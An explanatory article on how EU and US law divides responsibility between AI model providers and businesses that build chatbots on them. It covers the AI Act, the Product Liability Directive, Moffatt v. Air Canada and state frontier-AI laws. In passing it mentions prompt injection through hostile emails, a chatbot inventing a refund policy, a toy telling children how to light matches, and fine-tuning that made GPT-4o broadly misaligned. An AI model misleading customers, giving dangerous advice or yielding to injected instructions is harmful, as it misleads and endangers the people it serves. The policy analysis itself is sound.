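Suppose the shop serves customers in the EU. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a "provider" under the AI Act as anyone who develops a model or an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it or puts it to use under their own name. The company that trained the model is the provider of the model, and the shop is the provider of the chatbot, even if it paid a freelancer to build it. The shop is also the "deployer", because it uses the chatbot in its business. If the shop had instead installed a ready-made plugin sold under its maker's name, the maker would be the provider and the shop only the deployer.

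Since August 2, 2026, the provider of a customer service chatbot has had to make sure that people know they are dealing with AI by the time they first interact with it, according to *AI Transparency*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. A shop that provides one can do this with one line of text. It may also have to ensure that the chatbot's replies carry a machine-readable mark showing that AI wrote them, which it could hardly do alone. But the European Commission's guidelines only encourage model providers to build such marks into their models, according to the law firm William Fry's *Part 1 AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations*.

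Article 4 of the Act originally required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, weakened this to a duty to "take measures to support" staff's AI literacy. It added that companies need not guarantee any particular level. Lawmakers thought the stricter duty was too burdensome, especially for smaller companies. The shop could probably comply by giving its developer a short course, even if the course didn't mention prompt injection.

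None of this requires the shop to cap refunds or test the chatbot. The Act's detailed rules on testing, logging and human oversight apply only to *high-risk* systems, such as those that sort job applications. A support chatbot is not normally one of them. If the chatbot gives a stranger a customer's address, the shop may still have broken data protection law.

A new ban is much more specific about safeguards. Since December 2, 2026, nobody may market an AI system that foreseeably produces child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, unless the system has reasonable and adequate safeguards. The European Union's examples of safeguards include filters, safe prompt design and abuse detection. The ban applies to an integrator who builds a photo-editing app on somebody else's image model. An integrator who omitted the filters out of ignorance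 could still violate the ban, because it depends on what was reasonably foreseeable.

### What model providers must tell integrators

Providers of general-purpose models must give integrators documentation that enables "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*. This duty began in August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking it.

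The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture, number of parameters, maximum input size, licence and training data. The list omits known failures and test results. Providers must record their test results in a separate file, which the authorities can request. From a document with only the minimum, the shop's developer would learn how much text the model accepts, but not how often a hostile email can manipulate it.

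The minimum list doesn't replace the general duty. A provider that left out prompt injection would find it hard to argue that its documentation gave a good understanding of the model's limitations. The largest providers' system cards already include much more than the list requires, so the duty probably matters most for smaller providers.

Providers can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Its transparency chapter, reproduced in the European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025), covers the documents for both authorities and integrators. The Code's standard form marks which items each should receive. Signatories also agree to give integrators, on request, any further information needed to understand the model, normally within 14 days. The shop's developer could therefore ask how the model handles instructions hidden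 in an email, but only if they already knew about the danger. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, and xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security.

Makers of free and open-source models don't have to provide this documentation unless the EU classes the model as posing *systemic risk*. The Act presumes systemic risk for models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A shop that downloads a smaller open model may therefore get no safety documentation. Integrators who download open models also have the least help from filters.

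### When an integrator takes on more duties

The European Commission's guidelines set a high threshold for an integrator who fine-tunes a model to become its provider in law. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the modification must normally use more than a third of the computation that went into training the original model. Even then, the integrator has to document only their changes and the new training data.

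Suppose the shop fine-tunes a 100-billion-parameter model on 500 conversations of 1,000 tokens each, going through them three times. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so the total is 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 million, or about 9 × 10^17 operations. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* puts the threshold at a third of 10^25 operations if the original model poses systemic risk and the compute used to train it is unknown. That is nearly four million times what the shop's fine-tuning would use.

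The threshold spares small companies from paperwork, but the amount of computation used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much safety the model loses. The fine-tuning on insecure code that made GPT-4o broadly misaligned would also fall far below the threshold. However, the one-third rule is only an indication. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the legal test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

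If a company explicitly excludes use of its model in the EU and an integrator builds the model into a product for the EU market anyway, the integrator counts as the model's provider. Integrators who don't read the licence can therefore become providers without knowing it.

Changing an AI system's purpose can matter more than changing its model. If the shop's owner used the support chatbot to rank job applicants, the shop would become the provider of a high-risk system under the European Commission's *Article 25*. It would need a risk management system, technical documentation, human oversight and a formal assessment of whether the system meets the rules.

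If the shop had bought the chatbot as a finished product, the original provider would have to help. The 2026 amendments specify that this help includes technical documentation, access for testing and information about "known limitations and failure modes". But the original provider can avoid the duty by clearly stating that customers must not turn the product into a high-risk system.

If the shop built the chatbot on an API, it would need a written agreement with the model's provider about the information and technical access it requires. Article 25 provides no similar exemption from this duty, and both companies now risk fines for breaking it. A small shop has little bargaining power with OpenAI or Google, so it would probably have to accept standard terms. The Act explicitly requires disclosure of known failures only for high-risk uses, although ordinary integrators are less likely to have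 a specialist who could find those failures independently.

### The timetable after the 2026 amendments

The amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Date | What begins to apply in the EU |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | First bans and the original AI literacy duty |
| August 2, 2025 | Documentation duties for new general-purpose models |
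| August 2, 2026 | Fines for model providers, and the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI |
| December 2, 2026 | Ban on systems that produce intimate images without consent, and marking duty for older systems that generate content |
| August 2, 2027 | Documentation duties for models released before August 2025 |
| December 2, 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, originally due in August 2026 |
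| August 2, 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products such as toys, originally due in August 2027 |

The European Union exempts most high-risk systems already in use when the postponed rules take effect, until their design changes significantly. An integrator could therefore launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and temporarily avoid the rules. Providers often retire models after about a year, so the tool would soon need a new model, but the amendments do not settle whether replacing the model alone counts as a significant change.

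It is also unclear how many talking toys the 2028 rules will cover. AI counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, but not if it is used only for convenience or user assistance. A toymaker could describe a bear's conversation as entertainment, while a regulator could cite a bear that tells children where to find matches as evidence that failures in conversation endanger them.

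### Who pays after something goes wrong

A Canadian case concerned a policy invented by an airline's chatbot. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother's death. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. Its reply linked to the airline's real policy, which didn't allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

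In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation by its chatbot. The tribunal described Air Canada as arguing that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. It rejected that argument and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. It also saw no reason why Moffatt should have trusted one part of the site more than another. The tribunal awarded him about C$812, including interest and fees.

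On this reasoning, the shop would be responsible for an invented returns policy regardless of who trained the model or how little the chatbot's developer knew about AI. The decision came from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts. Few customers would bring a claim over a kettle, so the risk of being sued may not persuade many shops to test their chatbots.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers injuries caused by products put on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product, even if it runs in the cloud. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anybody was careless. A maker's ignorance is a defense only if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

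Suppose a talking toy bear explains how to light a match and a child is burned. The toymaker would be the obvious defendant. The model's provider might also be liable, as the maker of a component, if a defect in the model made the bear defective. But a component maker has a defence if the defect came from the design of the finished product. The provider would probably argue that the model was suitable for adults and that the toymaker chose to put it in a bear without adequate filters.

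If both were liable, the family could claim the full amount from either. The provider's contract terms could determine how the two companies split the cost, but could not limit what the family receives. Courts can also order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume that a defect existed or that it caused the harm when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove.

The Directive covers injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial losses or breaches of privacy, so it would not apply if the shop's chatbot misstated the returns policy or leaked an address. The chatbot is much more likely to do these things than to cause an injury.

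### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report incidents, and a first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

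These laws are mainly about catastrophes. SB 53, for example, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. It defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so it doesn't cover a company that only connects a model to its website.

Integrators may benefit indirectly from the three laws. SB 53 requires developers to publish a new frontier model's intended uses and general restrictions, and an audit might find a weakness that affects many applications. But none of the laws requires an integrator to test an application, limit the application's tools or train staff.

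States regulate some integrators according to what they build. California's SB 243 sets rules for companion chatbots, including what they must do when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, and the moratoriums in California and New York cover toys. These rules don't cover the shop's support chatbot either, so the shop's American customers would have to rely mostly on contract, consumer protection and negligence law.

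### Regulating upstream or downstream

Williams and colleagues compared three ways to deal with integrators who modify a model. They focused on the EU and the UK and on risks serious enough to justify regulating the models themselves.

| Approach | What it could involve | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate downstream | Integrators register, test the modified model and report incidents | Regulators can act directly against a risky modification | Costs fall heavily on small firms, which may lack access to the original model |
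| Regulate upstream | Providers vet customers, monitor or restrict fine-tuning and share information | Fewer companies to supervise, and many already do some of this | Providers can't foresee every modification or control open-weight models |
| Guidance and tort law (the law on compensation for harm) | Governments publish good practice, and courts decide who was careless | Needs little or no new legislation | Firms can ignore guidance, and victims may struggle to prove their case |

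The researchers recommend starting with voluntary guidance for both providers and the customers who modify their models. Any regulation of providers should also require them to consider how customers might modify their models and to add safeguards where feasible. Governments should watch for harm from modified models and be ready to regulate a small group of integrators. One reason for caution is that the researchers found confirmed cases of such harm "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because harm is hard to trace to a modification.

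Under one proposal, an integrator who modified a regulated model would have duties of their own if they knowingly weakened its safeguards significantly or had other reasons to believe the risk had become unacceptable. They would have to register and show that the model was still safe enough.

This would work better against reckless developers than inexperienced ones. A developer who accidentally weakens a model's refusals while fine-tuning it to sound friendlier would probably meet neither condition. The researchers suggest that an explicit warning from the provider could count as a reason to believe there was a risk. Displaying such a warning before each fine-tuning job would inform developers and make it harder for them to plead ignorance.

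The proposal does not cover integrators who use a model unchanged. The researchers count even prompting as a modification, which could bring in almost every integrator. But they are concerned with modifications that make a model more dangerous or remove its protections, and omitting a refund cap does neither.

People who want model providers to carry most of the legal duties can point out that providers have the money and specialists, and that the gravest dangers, such as help with biological weapons, come from the model's own abilities. Regulating a few companies also takes much less work. If each of the four million developers using OpenAI's tools in 2025 had to spend ten hours on compliance, that would take 40 million hours, or more than 20,000 years of full-time work. Williams and colleagues add that there may not be enough safety experts to help so many firms, so the quality of the work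 could fall.

The argument against holding model providers responsible is that only the application's developer knows how it will be used. If providers were liable for a shop's false refunds, they might ban refund tools or store every conversation. Strict duties on providers could also give the largest companies more power over everyone who builds on their models.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* argues that model developers and the businesses that adapt their models should share responsibility. Developers know how their models fail but not what customers will use them for, while the businesses are often smaller and less technically capable. The article proposes that the business using the AI should remain mainly responsible in regulated fields such as finance, but that suppliers should also answer for risks according to their knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm.

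The provider can test for prompt injection, publish the results and set safe defaults for millions of customers, so it should be responsible for doing so. The shop can easily check the customer's identity and cap refunds, so it should be responsible for both. Responsibility is harder to assign when the integrator has control but lacks knowledge, as when fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals without the integrator noticing. It seems fairer there to require the provider to warn or test than to expect the integrator to discover the problem alone.

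The party best placed to prevent a failure may not be the one best placed to remedy it. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between stopping a harm, correcting it, compensating the victim and preventing it in the first place. If a shop's plugin leaked customers' addresses, only the plugin's maker might be able to fix the code, but the customers would most likely seek compensation from the shop. The shop could then try to recover the money from the maker, but it might have little leverage because switching suppliers could be expensive.

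### Voluntary standards

Some standards do cover what integrators should do. ETSI TS 104 223, which the European standards body ETSI published in 2025, sets out 13 principles for securing AI from design to retirement. The standard, based on a voluntary British code, assigns tasks to developers, system operators and the people who control the data, though in a small business one person may have all three roles. Its provisions include training staff about AI threats, giving an AI system only the permissions it needs, and logging what it does. These would address several of the shop's main risks.

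The standard is voluntary, and developers who don't know about prompt injection are unlikely to know about ETSI. It could reach more businesses if large customers, insurers or IT consultants asked for it, as some clients already do with security certificates. Courts might also give it weight, since Williams and colleagues note that government guidance can influence how a court judges whether a developer took reasonable care. If a well-known standard told businesses to limit an AI system's permissions, a shop whose chatbot could read every customer's order would find it harder to argue that it had taken reasonable care.
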